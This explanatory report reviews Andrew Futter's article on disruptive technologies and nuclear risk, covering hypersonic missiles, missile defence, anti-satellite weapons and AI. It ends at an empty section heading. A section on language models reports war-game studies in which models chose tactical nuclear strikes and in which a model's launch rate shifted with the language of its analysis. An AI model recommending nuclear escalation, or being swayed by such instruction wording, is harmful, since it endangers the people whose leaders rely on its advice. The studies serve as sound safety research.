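# Andrew Futter's "Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks: What's New and What Matters"

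## What does the article argue, and what was it answering?

Andrew Futter's *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks: What's New and What Matters* (2022) is about how new military technology affects the danger of nuclear war. It appeared in *Survival*, the bimonthly journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (volume 64, issue 1, pages 99–120). Futter asks what is new and what matters in a debate where he saw a good deal of hype and fear.

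Futter argues that nuclear risk is changing, in many cases for the worse, and that several pressures could seriously harm stability if governments leave them unchecked. He calls the dangers "real and growing" but expects governments to be able to manage them, because he regards these developments as fundamentally political and thinks political mechanisms can reduce the risks.

The claim about politics makes this more than a bland middle position because it affects which remedies make sense. If political decisions are driving events, the remedies lie in agreements, restraint and talks between rivals. Quieter submarines, more interceptors and faster warning would be the natural response if technology were driving events by itself, but otherwise they could make the problem worse.

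Futter is Professor of International Politics at the University of Leicester, where he has worked since 2012. His books include *Hacking the Bomb* (2018), on cyber threats to nuclear weapons, and a textbook, *The Politics of Nuclear Weapons*. According to its website, his research project, The Third Nuclear Age, ran from August 2020 to July 2025 and was funded by a European Research Council grant of €1,642,826.

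The article is one of several texts from that project. In March 2021 Futter published a primer for European officials, *Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology* (2021), which ends with seven policy recommendations. In the slides for an October 2021 lecture, *"Emerging" Technologies and Deterrence Stability in the 21st Century* (2021), he already asked what is new and what matters. *Survival* accepted the article on 17 December 2021, about ten weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It appeared in *Survival February–March 2022*, which the IISS subtitled "The Reckoning: Russia, Ukraine and NATO". In April 2022 the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace published the longer and more sweeping *Deterrence, Disruptive Technology and Disarmament in the Third Nuclear Age* (2022). The University of Leicester publicised that paper and the article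 together in a press release, *Nuclear expert cautions against unfamiliar new nuclear age* (2022).

Futter's article examines "five disruptive dynamics", but its abstract does not name them, and his other texts give different lists. The primer has chapters on five technologies: hypersonic weapons, missile defence, artificial intelligence and automation, counterspace weapons, and computer network operations (his term for what most people call cyber attacks). The lecture's five headings are sensors and second-strike forces, hypersonic missiles, "full spectrum" missile defence, complexity across new domains such as space and the information environment, and AI and automation. The Hiroshima paper divides the subject into three military missions instead. The lecture's list is the best guess, because the lecture is closest to the article in date and wording. The reasoning attributed to Futter on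 each technology in this report comes from these companion texts, not from the article.

### How deterrence by retaliation works

Nuclear deterrence between great powers rests on the threat of retaliation. State A refrains from attacking state B because B could survive A's worst attack with enough weapons left to devastate A. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. When both sides have one, each is vulnerable to the other and neither gains by striking first. If neither side sees an advantage in racing to build more arms either, the situation is called strategic stability.

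Deterrence therefore depends more on how many warheads would survive an attack than on how many a state owns. An opponent can normally locate missiles in fixed silos and aircraft on their bases, but quiet submarines and missile launchers that move by road or rail between hiding places are much harder to find. In the Hiroshima paper, Futter describes these hidden and mobile systems as "essentially the bedrock" of great-power deterrence strategy. The reasoning is that a state will not attack if it cannot be confident of destroying them, because any that survive could be used to retaliate.

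Surviving weapons are of little use if nobody can order their launch. States therefore depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the networks that inform leaders, and the channels that carry authorised orders to the forces. An opponent who could disable NC3's sensors or communications might prevent a state from using its weapons without destroying any of them. Futter thinks leaders who suspect such tampering might become more cautious, but he considers it equally likely that they would feel pressure to escalate, because they could no longer trust their weapons or the information reaching them.

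This is why analysts call a technology "destabilising" when it threatens hidden forces or NC3. The word refers to incentives. Suppose B comes to believe that A can find its mobile launchers. B then has a reason to fire them in a crisis before it loses them, and a reason to build more or keep them on higher alert in peacetime. This gives A reasons to worry in turn, even if neither side wants a war. In a report for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto write that these technologies can cause the same three harms: weaker second-strike forces, more instability in crises, and arms races.

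The same logic applies to missile defences. Suppose a country with twenty interceptors faces a rival with a hundred missiles. If the rival fires first, the interceptors make little difference. But if the country strikes first and destroys ninety of the missiles, its interceptors face only ten, and it might hope to escape almost unharmed. Futter and Zala (2021), in *Strategic non-nuclear weapons and the onset of a Third Nuclear Age*, make the general point that a defence can matter a great deal if it only has to stop what survives a first strike. They therefore object to judging any one of these weapons by itself. In a first strike, sensors would find the targets, precise conventional weapons or hacking would disable them, and missile defences would intercept what the rival could still launch.

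Futter and Zala's argument is about the fear of a disarming strike with non-nuclear means alone. Such a strike was not technically feasible when they wrote, and they allow that it may never be, but governments plan against what a rival may be able to do in ten or twenty years. They quote Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary under President Kennedy, on having had to build American forces to balance Soviet ones "that we believed might exist tomorrow".

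### What Futter objects to in the debate

Futter first objects that writers on the subject use the labels "emerging", "new" and "disruptive" almost interchangeably. In the Hiroshima paper he separates them. An emerging technology is one that nobody has yet demonstrated. A new technology is one that a state has recently deployed. A disruptive technology is one that could affect deterrence and stability, whatever its age. A technology can fit one label without fitting the others. Missile defence is an idea from the 1940s, so it is hardly emerging, yet it may be highly disruptive. A new weapon can change very little if it does a job that older weapons already did.

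A year earlier, in the primer, Futter drew these distinctions differently. He preferred the joint phrase "emerging and disruptive" because it covers older challenges that have grown in importance as well as novel ones. He defined it broadly, as weapons, support systems and subsystems that states have significantly improved, recently deployed or could soon develop, and that could change how nuclear operations, deterrence, arms control or crisis management work. He then put "emerging" in quotation marks in the title of his October lecture, and used only "disruptive" in the *Survival* title. The change makes sense because "disruptive" is the only one of the three labels that describes effects, and the question "what matters?" is about effects.

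He also complains that people lump different threats together. A device that might help one country track another's submarines poses a different problem from a weapon whose flight path confuses a radar operator, and both differ from malware in a launch system. The danger also varies by country, which a general statement that "submarines are becoming vulnerable" leaves out. In the lecture, Futter notes that American and British submarines are very quiet and have good access to deep water, while Russia's and China's do not, and that North Korea's mobile missiles might be easier to find than those of countries with vast territories.

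Futter also criticizes worst-case thinking, by which he means taking the most alarming use of a technology, assuming that it works, and ignoring the obstacles and countermeasures. This criticism is somewhat at odds with his own work. He and Zala had argued that fear of a worst case will shape nuclear policy even if the worst case never arrives, and he writes in the primer that perceptions of where technology is heading will probably matter as much as technical realities, if not more. The two positions are compatible, but only just, since an analyst can think a disarming strike improbable and still report that Moscow and Beijing plan against one. In practice, though, showing that a fear is exaggerated does not remove the danger if the people who hold it command nuclear weapons and remain unpersuaded.

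History supports Futter's complaint about novelty. In the primer he points to three earlier waves of concern: a 1971 collection on the impact of new technologies on the arms race, and studies from 1983 and 1987 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The 1987 study, *Emerging Technologies in the Strategic Arena: A Primer*, has a title much like Futter's own. The 1983 study, Carl Builder's *Strategic Conflict Without Nuclear Weapons*, is slightly at odds with Futter's Hiroshima paper, which presents the non-nuclear character of today's weapons as the genuinely new element. He concedes there that many of the ideas go back decades. By novelty he means what states can now build, or may soon be able to build, after forty years of progress in computing and sensors.

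Futter also thinks this round of innovation differs from earlier ones for other reasons. Most past innovations, such as the stealthy submarine, strengthened deterrence by making retaliation more certain, but many of the current ones could weaken it. Two superpowers once did nearly all of the innovating, whereas every leading nuclear-armed state now takes part. In the primer he adds that the technologies are maturing together and depend on one another, so their combined effect matters more than any single one. Although he criticises hype, he takes the danger seriously, and writes in the primer of "a perfect storm of technological developments".

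The last complaint, about technological determinism, is the most important for Futter's thesis. Determinism is the belief that technology drives social outcomes. Futter argues instead that people decide what to build, where to put it and what to threaten with it. His best illustration is American missile defence. The United States justified its interceptors and long-range conventional weapons mainly by the threat from smaller adversaries such as North Korea and Iran. But interceptors stationed in Asia against North Korea will have some capability against China, or China may believe they do. Defences aimed at Iran raise the same problem for Russia. China and Russia have both explicitly linked their nuclear modernisation to these American programmes.

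A determinist could accept that story and draw the opposite conclusion. The equipment could do more than Washington said it intended, so Washington's assurances did not reassure Moscow or Beijing. Futter's more careful formulations allow for this. He and Zala write that technical developments and changes in threat perception reinforce each other, which is a weaker claim than the primer's "primacy of politics over technology" and easier to defend. Technology sets the range of what governments can do and must fear, but within that range they can still choose and bargain. From 1972 to 2002 a treaty limited American and Soviet (later Russian) missile defences because both sides saw that leaving themselves open to retaliation would help restrain the arms race. The treaty ended because the United States made a political decision to withdraw.

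### The Third Nuclear Age

The article builds on a larger idea that Futter and Zala had set out in February 2021. Many Western writers divide nuclear history into two ages. In the first, from 1945 to about 1990, the main fear was a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the main safeguard was mutual vulnerability. In the second, attention moved to the spread of nuclear weapons to "rogue" states and terrorists. Some American strategists doubted that threats of retaliation (deterrence by punishment) would work on such opponents, so they looked for ways to stop an attack from succeeding (deterrence by denial).

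On this account, the third age grows out of the second. Weapons that the United States developed to counter small adversaries have spread to Russia, China and India just as great-power rivalry has returned. Futter and Zala call them strategic non-nuclear weapons, which are conventional, digital and other non-nuclear means of threatening an opponent's nuclear forces or defending against them. They expect these weapons to shape nuclear policy as much as nuclear weapons do. In his lecture slides, Futter dates the new age from 2020, with a question mark.

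Futter and Zala write that nuclear ages "begin in the mind" and become real when enough officials act on them by buying weapons or leaving treaties. Futter also grants that the scheme reflects a Western and largely American point of view, and that scholars disagree about the number of ages; Ariel Levite was already writing about a fourth in 2009. The concept has since become even looser. According to the project's website, the work began with strategic non-nuclear weapons and expanded to include geopolitics and norms. The resulting book, Futter, Castelli and colleagues' *The Global Third Nuclear Age* (2025), covers the security politics of 20 countries.

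Futter and Zala think the third age could take several forms because governments create it. They sketch four: an arms race in both nuclear and non-nuclear weapons; a temporary advantage for one state, which it might try to exploit; restraint through arms control and shared norms; and a world in which non-nuclear weapons take over deterrence and nuclear weapons lose their value. In the lecture, Futter described restraint as perhaps the most appealing and the arms race as perhaps the most likely. Six months later, in the Hiroshima paper, he still thought proliferation and instability were most likely, "especially in the wake of the war in Ukraine".

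## What is new about hypersonic missiles, missile defence and space weapons?

These three technologies are closely connected. As Futter notes in the primer, many analysts think Russia developed its hypersonic missiles to get past future American missile defences. Those defences need satellites to spot launches and track warheads, and the satellites are obvious targets for anti-satellite weapons.

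### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic speed is anything above Mach 5, or five times the speed of sound (6,174 km per hour). Long-range missiles have flown that fast for decades, so analysts usually reserve the term "hypersonic missile" for those that can also manoeuvre at such speeds inside the atmosphere.

A ballistic missile's rocket burns for a few minutes, after which the warhead coasts through space and falls back in an arc. A hypersonic glide vehicle launches on the same kind of rocket but soon levels off and glides through the upper atmosphere at about 30 km, steering as it goes, before descending on its target. Russia's Avangard and China's DF-ZF are gliders, and both reportedly entered service in 2019. A hypersonic cruise missile flies lower, at about 20 km, and is powered by a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air rushing through it at supersonic speed. Scramjets are hard to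 build, and Futter quotes a comparison to "keeping a match alight in a hurricane".

In October 2021, reports emerged that China had sent a hypersonic weapon into orbit, around the globe and back down. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, called this a "near Sputnik moment". The Mitchell Institute (2022), an American think tank for air and space power, wrote that US warning systems could not track missiles that manoeuvre at hypersonic speeds.

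Futter thinks people exaggerate how different gliders are from ballistic missiles. Ballistic missiles such as the American Minuteman III and the Russian Sarmat can also exceed Mach 15. Some ballistic warheads can change course to a limited extent, and a ballistic missile flown on a lower path than usual gives less warning. Gliders lose speed as they turn and descend, so defences near the target may hit them more easily than ballistic warheads. He therefore places gliders and ballistic missiles on a continuum. The Chinese test fits this view. *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, points out that the method was a variation on a Soviet system of the 1960s.

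Over intercontinental distances, a hypersonic glider would arrive no sooner than a ballistic missile, but ground-based radar would detect it much later. The rough calculations here are not Futter's. A glider averaging 5 km per second (about Mach 15) would take 33 minutes to cover 10,000 km, and an intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them, so a ground radar can detect an object at height h from a distance of about √(2Rh + h²), where R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km. A ballistic warhead 1,000 km up becomes detectable about 3,700 km away, which leaves perhaps ten minutes of warning. A glider at 30 km becomes detectable only about 620 km away, and it covers that distance in two minutes.

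Countries that rely on ground radar would therefore lose most of their warning. Those with infrared satellites would lose much less, because the satellites can detect the rocket's hot exhaust in both cases. The United States, where alarm was greatest, has had such satellites for decades.

The Mitchell Institute's complaint was about tracking, though, and a defender who sees a launch still does not know where the weapon is going. Once a ballistic warhead is coasting, a computer can estimate where it will land. A glider can turn hundreds of miles to either side, and its target is almost impossible to determine until the last seconds, according to a 2022 article from the US Air Force's Air University. Futter replies that uncertainty about targets is an old problem that also affects ballistic missiles. This is only partly convincing, since most ballistic warheads do not steer. With gliders, a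 government could know for half an hour that an attack was coming but not whether the target was its capital, its missile fields or a neighbour.

#### What the war in Ukraine has shown

On 18 March 2022, Russia fired a hypersonic missile at an arms depot in western Ukraine. Boyd (2022) starts from this attack in *How Hypersonic Missiles Work and the Significant Threats They Pose*. The American Patriot system can stop at least one Russian missile, the Zircon, although *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* expected both the Zircon and the Kinzhal to evade such defences. In June 2026, Ukraine shot down every missile in one attack on Kyiv, including Zircons, according to Geekweek Interia's *NATO dotrzymało słowa, Ukraina strąciła wszystkie superpociski Rosji* (2026).

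Ukraine has not been able to keep this up. Between September and late November 2026, it intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or about 8% of those fired, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). The percentage depends on an outside estimate that Russia launched 331. 24 Kanal's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російської балістики за три місяці* (2026) links the low rate to a shortage of Patriot interceptors. Results also varied widely between attacks. In September, President Zelensky put the interception rate for one attack on Kyiv at 60%, according to Militarnyi's *Zelensky* (2026).

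These figures support Futter's continuum, since a shortage of interceptors lets ordinary ballistic missiles through as well. They cannot show whether hypersonic missiles are harder to stop, because the Ukrainian count combines hypersonic and ballistic missiles. They are also weak evidence about Avangard or the DF-ZF, which have much longer ranges than the missiles Russia has been firing at Kyiv.

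The Zircon may be less exotic than Russia claimed. On 31 August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that it was a solid-fuelled ballistic missile, not a cruise missile, with a range of 1,000 km and a lower speed than previously believed. The agency has an interest in belittling a Russian weapon, but it was describing one that Russia had repeatedly fired at Ukrainian cities. Rushton (2026), in *Ukraine's military intelligence reveals capabilities of Russian Zircon missiles*, adds that the newest Patriot interceptor is Ukraine's only available defence against it. Futter's primer lists the Zircon as an example of a hypersonic cruise missile. If the Ukrainians are right, this classification is wrong, and the error shows how blurred the categories are.

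### Missile defence

A defender can try to hit a ballistic missile in three phases of its flight. In the boost phase, while the rocket is burning, the missile is relatively slow and its path is clear. But this phase lasts only minutes, and the defender normally has to be close to the launch site. In mid-course, the warhead coasts through space at thousands of kilometres per hour, perhaps surrounded by decoys. In the terminal phase, the warhead falls towards its target, so the defender has to protect each target separately, and debris from the interception may fall on the target. In general, the earlier the interception, the larger the area a system can protect. Early systems used explosions, some of them nuclear, to destroy warheads, while most modern interceptors collide with them.

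Futter stresses that "missile defence" covers very different systems. A Patriot battery protects a small area from shorter-range missiles and has no effect on strategic stability, unlike a system that might protect a whole country. Some systems fall in between, such as Aegis, which the United States has put on ships in the Mediterranean and on land in Romania and Poland. NATO says the European sites are meant to stop missiles from the Middle East, but certain Aegis interceptors might also help defend the United States.

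The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept both superpowers open to retaliation by nearly forbidding national missile defences. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. The United States defended a field of long-range missiles, but shut the system down soon after it became operational in 1975. The Soviet Union defended Moscow with a system that still operates. Even that single site has affected Britain, which has always had to take it into account when planning its own nuclear force.

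Futter doubts that today's defences would work well against a sophisticated attack, but he writes that Russia will probably dislike American missile defences whatever they can do, because "the spectre of the future matters as much as what is deployed now". In the Hiroshima paper, he adds that a country with missile defences may take greater risks if it believes they work. This could happen even if the belief is false.

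#### Golden Dome

President Trump's Golden Dome programme has made that future more concrete. His executive order of January 2025 called for defences against every kind of missile attack "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which went well beyond the earlier justification of defending against North Korea and Iran.

The current plan is narrower. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it would give priority to defending against attacks by rogue states and "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage should link existing defences by 2028. A second stage, due by 2035, would add technologies such as directed-energy weapons. The first stage will not entirely reassure Russia and China, because they are among the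 few countries that could attempt a decapitation strike.

The space-based interceptors are the most disputed part. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes them as satellites designed to ram ballistic missiles that are still boosting. Interceptors in orbit do not need a base near the launch site, but a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and spends only a small part of that time near any given site. Most of the interceptors would therefore be out of reach when a missile took off, so the system could need thousands of them (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). None is in orbit yet. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

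Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs independently for Congress, put it at $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that did everything in the executive order. The figures cover different periods and probably different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its design.

Golden Dome's funding is also in doubt. Trump asked for most of the next year's money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass budget measures without the opposition's votes. In August the programme's head warned that it would probably end without the extra money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026). In November a Republican-led committee cut the request heavily in a draft bill and objected to the reliance on reconciliation, according to Lawrence's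 *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026). By then the Republicans had lost control of Congress in the midterm elections.

If Futter is right that states fear future capabilities, these difficulties will do little to reassure Russia or China. A Russian official deciding today how many missiles the country will need in 2040 cannot safely assume that the US Congress will keep refusing to pay.

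### Space weapons

How easily an attacker can reach a satellite depends mostly on its height, and so does what the satellite can do.

| Orbit | Height | Time to circle the Earth | Main military uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100–2,000 km | 90–120 minutes | Detailed photography, radar imaging, electronic eavesdropping |
| Medium | 2,000–24,000 km | 2–14 hours | Navigation (such as GPS), detecting nuclear explosions |
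| Geostationary | About 35,800 km | 24 hours, so it stays above one place | Communications, infrared warning of missile launches |

A missile fired from the ground can reach low orbit within minutes. China destroyed a weather satellite at 850 km in 2007, the United States a reconnaissance satellite at 250 km in 2008, and India a satellite at 282 km in 2019. Reaching geostationary orbit takes a much more powerful rocket and several hours, so the other side would probably notice the missile coming.

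This qualifies another of the Mitchell Institute's warnings, that America's missile-warning satellites are "undefended and locked into highly predictable orbits". Their height gives them some protection from missiles, but not from jamming, lasers or hacking. Futter also notes that satellites can manoeuvre or carry countermeasures, and that some analysts doubt whether a large-scale attack on them is feasible. He is more worried about how a government would interpret a limited attack.

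Suppose that in a conventional war one side disables the other's photographic satellites. The victim loses sight of some troops and ships, which is an ordinary military loss. If the attacker disables infrared warning satellites, the victim can no longer be sure of detecting a nuclear launch and may conclude that the attacker is preparing one. The attacker's motive may have been purely conventional, because the same satellites help to guide missile defences. Hypersonic gliders would make this worse, because if ground radars can give only two minutes' warning, a country depends even more on its satellites for earlier warning.

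Golden Dome's space-based interceptors would be another kind of target for anti-satellite weapons, and they would have to fly in low orbit, which is the easiest to reach. Missile defence and anti-satellite weapons also overlap technically, as Futter points out, since hitting a satellite in low orbit is much like hitting a warhead in space. The United States used a modified missile-defence interceptor to shoot down a satellite in 2008. Russia and China could therefore suspect that any large American missile-defence system was also a weapon against their satellites.

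#### The attempt to stop anti-satellite tests

In March 2021 Futter proposed a moratorium on testing anti-satellite weapons and perhaps a ban on deploying the kind that fly straight up from the ground. He also suggested that governments promise not to attack certain satellites, such as those that warn of nuclear attack. On 15 November 2021, Russia fired a missile at one of its own defunct satellites and left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit.

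The idea of a test moratorium then made some progress. In April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. More than thirty other countries made the same pledge over the next two years, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed it by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. These three are the only other countries that have destroyed satellites with such missiles, and none of them has made the pledge.

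The pledge covers only tests, so it would not forbid an attack in wartime, and it does not apply to jammers, lasers or weapons already in orbit. Recent worries about Russia and China mostly concern methods it does not cover. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Vladimir Putin denied it, but two months later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Such a weapon would damage satellites indiscriminately, including Russia's own. In March 2025 Guetlein, then the second most senior officer in the US Space Force, said that Chinese satellites had been practising close manoeuvres around one another, which he compared to dogfighting.

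### Hypersonic weapons and the end of New START

Futter wanted governments to bring hypersonic weapons into nuclear arms control, most simply through New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. He noted that the treaty could count gliders launched by long-range ballistic missiles because it already counted those missiles. Shorter-range weapons would need new agreements. He suggested keeping nuclear and conventional hypersonic missiles apart, lengthening the time they take to launch, and agreeing not to deploy them in Europe, where Russia fired one at Ukraine a year later.

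*Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* is sceptical of such proposals in general because nobody had established which feature of hypersonic weapons threatens stability, so a treaty might solve the wrong problem or even make matters worse. This objection is weaker against counting gliders under New START, which does not require identifying what makes them special. Futter's continuum argument also supports counting them, because if gliders and ballistic missiles are variations on one weapon, one limit can cover both.

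But New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two sides negotiated, but Trump turned this down. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. After six months, no dialogue was under way, according to a source quoted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has consistently refused to join such talks, arguing that it has far fewer nuclear weapons than either of the other two countries.

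The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), its director Daryl Kimball called the outcome useful but "woefully insufficient". He proposed that the three countries, together with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers. Such a freeze would probably cover Avangard, which is carried by a long-range missile, but would do little about weapons such as the Zircon.

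## What is new about artificial intelligence and cyber operations?

Artificial intelligence (AI) and hacking tools consist mostly of software, so they are harder to observe and to limit by treaty than missiles and satellites, which rival governments can photograph and at least partly count.

### Automation in nuclear forces

Nuclear forces have used automation for decades. Futter notes that the United States and Russia both built partly automated early-warning systems during the Cold War. He also cites Russia's "dead hand", a system meant to make retaliation possible even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Most software in nuclear forces today follows "if-then" rules written by people, and militaries like it because it is predictable. Machine-learning systems instead derive their rules from large sets of examples, which makes them more capable but harder to predict. Futter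 thinks it is "not preordained" that wider use of AI will greatly increase nuclear risk.

Futter's view of AI depends on what it is used for. Early-warning software that sorted real launches from false alarms more quickly and reliably would give leaders more time, which would help stability. Some cruise missiles already navigate by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Better guidance could make conventional warheads accurate enough for jobs that once needed nuclear ones, which could add to fears of a non-nuclear first strike. AI might also help find submarines and mobile launchers.

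Futter also discusses self-steering delivery vehicles, especially Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that Vladimir Putin said Russia had tested in October 2025. Futter treats Poseidon as the one exception to nuclear-armed states' reluctance to hand their most critical operations to machines. Ballistic missiles also fly to their targets without human help, which makes the exception less clear-cut, but they arrive in about half an hour. A torpedo takes far longer to cross an ocean, and the crisis could end while it was still on its way. Futter sees a similar command problem with any nuclear weapon that could wait near its target, as Israel's Harpy drone does with a conventional warhead.

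Futter mentions deepfakes, or realistic fake recordings, in only one sentence, as a form of disinformation that could start or worsen a nuclear crisis. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and Zelensky quickly denied it. Fakes have since become much more convincing, and a leader who believed missiles were on their way would have only minutes to check whether a recording was real.

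#### The limits Futter saw in 2021

Futter expected several obstacles to slow the use of AI in nuclear forces. Machine learning needs a lot of data, and there is very little for some nuclear tasks. Users may not be able to tell how a system reached its conclusion. An opponent could hack the system, feed it false signals or corrupt its training data, and Futter thought this danger would probably grow as systems became more sophisticated.

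Keeping a human in charge only partly solves the problem, because people can trust a machine too much or too little. Futter calls the first automation bias and the second a trust gap. But distrust can be the right response. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

A simple calculation (not Futter's) shows why it is hard to know how far to trust a warning system. Suppose the system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, the probability that an alarm is real is about 0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.0001), or 1%. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in a hundred, the same alarm is 99% likely to be real. An officer therefore has to judge the other side's intentions to decide how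 far to trust an alarm. This fits Futter's claim that nuclear risk is political at root. It also means that a leader who wrongly expects an attack will tend to believe a false alarm.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Futter's primer does not discuss large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models are now entering defence and national-security work, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI. Jensen and colleagues do not want the models to make nuclear decisions, and are concerned that they may shape the assessments and options that reach the people who do.

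Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed superpowers. The models played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

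Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on the battlefield, in 95% of the games. (King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes this figure as the share of scenarios with nuclear threats, but the paper counts actual use.) Models threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76% of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of simulated accidents. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

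GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A military that had tested it only in crises without deadlines would have thought it much more cautious than it was.

Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, which the team varied by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

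Part of the gap between 95% and 2% comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices per game, and a game counted if it included at least one nuclear strike. If a model chose a nuclear strike 2% of the time and each choice were independent, the chance of at least one strike in 31 choices would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of the games. Payne's models faced opponents who kept escalating, and some were told that the opportunity might not come again. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time, so no crisis could build up.

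Neither number forecasts what a model would recommend in a real crisis. The more useful finding for military planners is how easily the recommendations changed. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

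Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of a model's analysis could change whether it launched nuclear weapons. In the deliberately extreme scenario, only one country had nuclear weapons, launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. But when its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93%. When the instruction asked for Japanese analysis instead, and the rest of the prompt stayed in English, the rate was 37%.

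Such a one-sided game is weak evidence about a confrontation between nuclear powers, but it does show that a seemingly harmless instruction about how to write up an analysis can make a model recommend a nuclear strike more than twice as often.

### Which of Futter's limits still hold?

Computing power is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2021. Data is also less of an obstacle, at least for staff work such as summarising intelligence or drafting options, because a general-purpose model can do these jobs without special training. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that AI models can take in more information than people, especially unstructured material, and process it faster. But data on real nuclear attacks is as scarce as ever, and more computing power cannot make up for that. Payne points out that there are only 80 years of experience with nuclear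 weapons and no case of their use in a crisis between great powers.

Language models can produce written reasons for their decisions, which older warning systems could not. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. But it is hard to know whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Claude Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs in which its English analysis used moral language, and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. Touchent could not tell whether the moral reasoning caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

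Unpredictability remains a serious problem, and Futter gives it as the reason militaries prefer rule-based software. Jensen and colleagues tested language models using a setting that allows random variation, which developers can change to make answers more repeatable. But repeatable answers are not necessarily cautious. Of the eight models tested, Gemini was the most consistent in crisis scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

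Deception is also still a danger. Many experts, including former military officials, have warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making systems and lead to hasty launch decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

None of these three experiments tested automation bias, because none had a human decision-maker using a model's advice. A model that gives fluent reasons for every recommendation may be harder to doubt than a warning light. But an officer who asks the same question twice and gets two different answers may ignore the model's advice altogether. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models work together. This seems the most important gap in the evidence, since governments say that people will make the final decision.

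Futter was right that more AI does not automatically mean more nuclear risk. His claim is strongest for warning and launch systems that run on predictable rules, and weaker for the analysis and planning around them, where language models are easiest to introduce and officials may not think of the models as part of the nuclear system.

### Hacking nuclear systems

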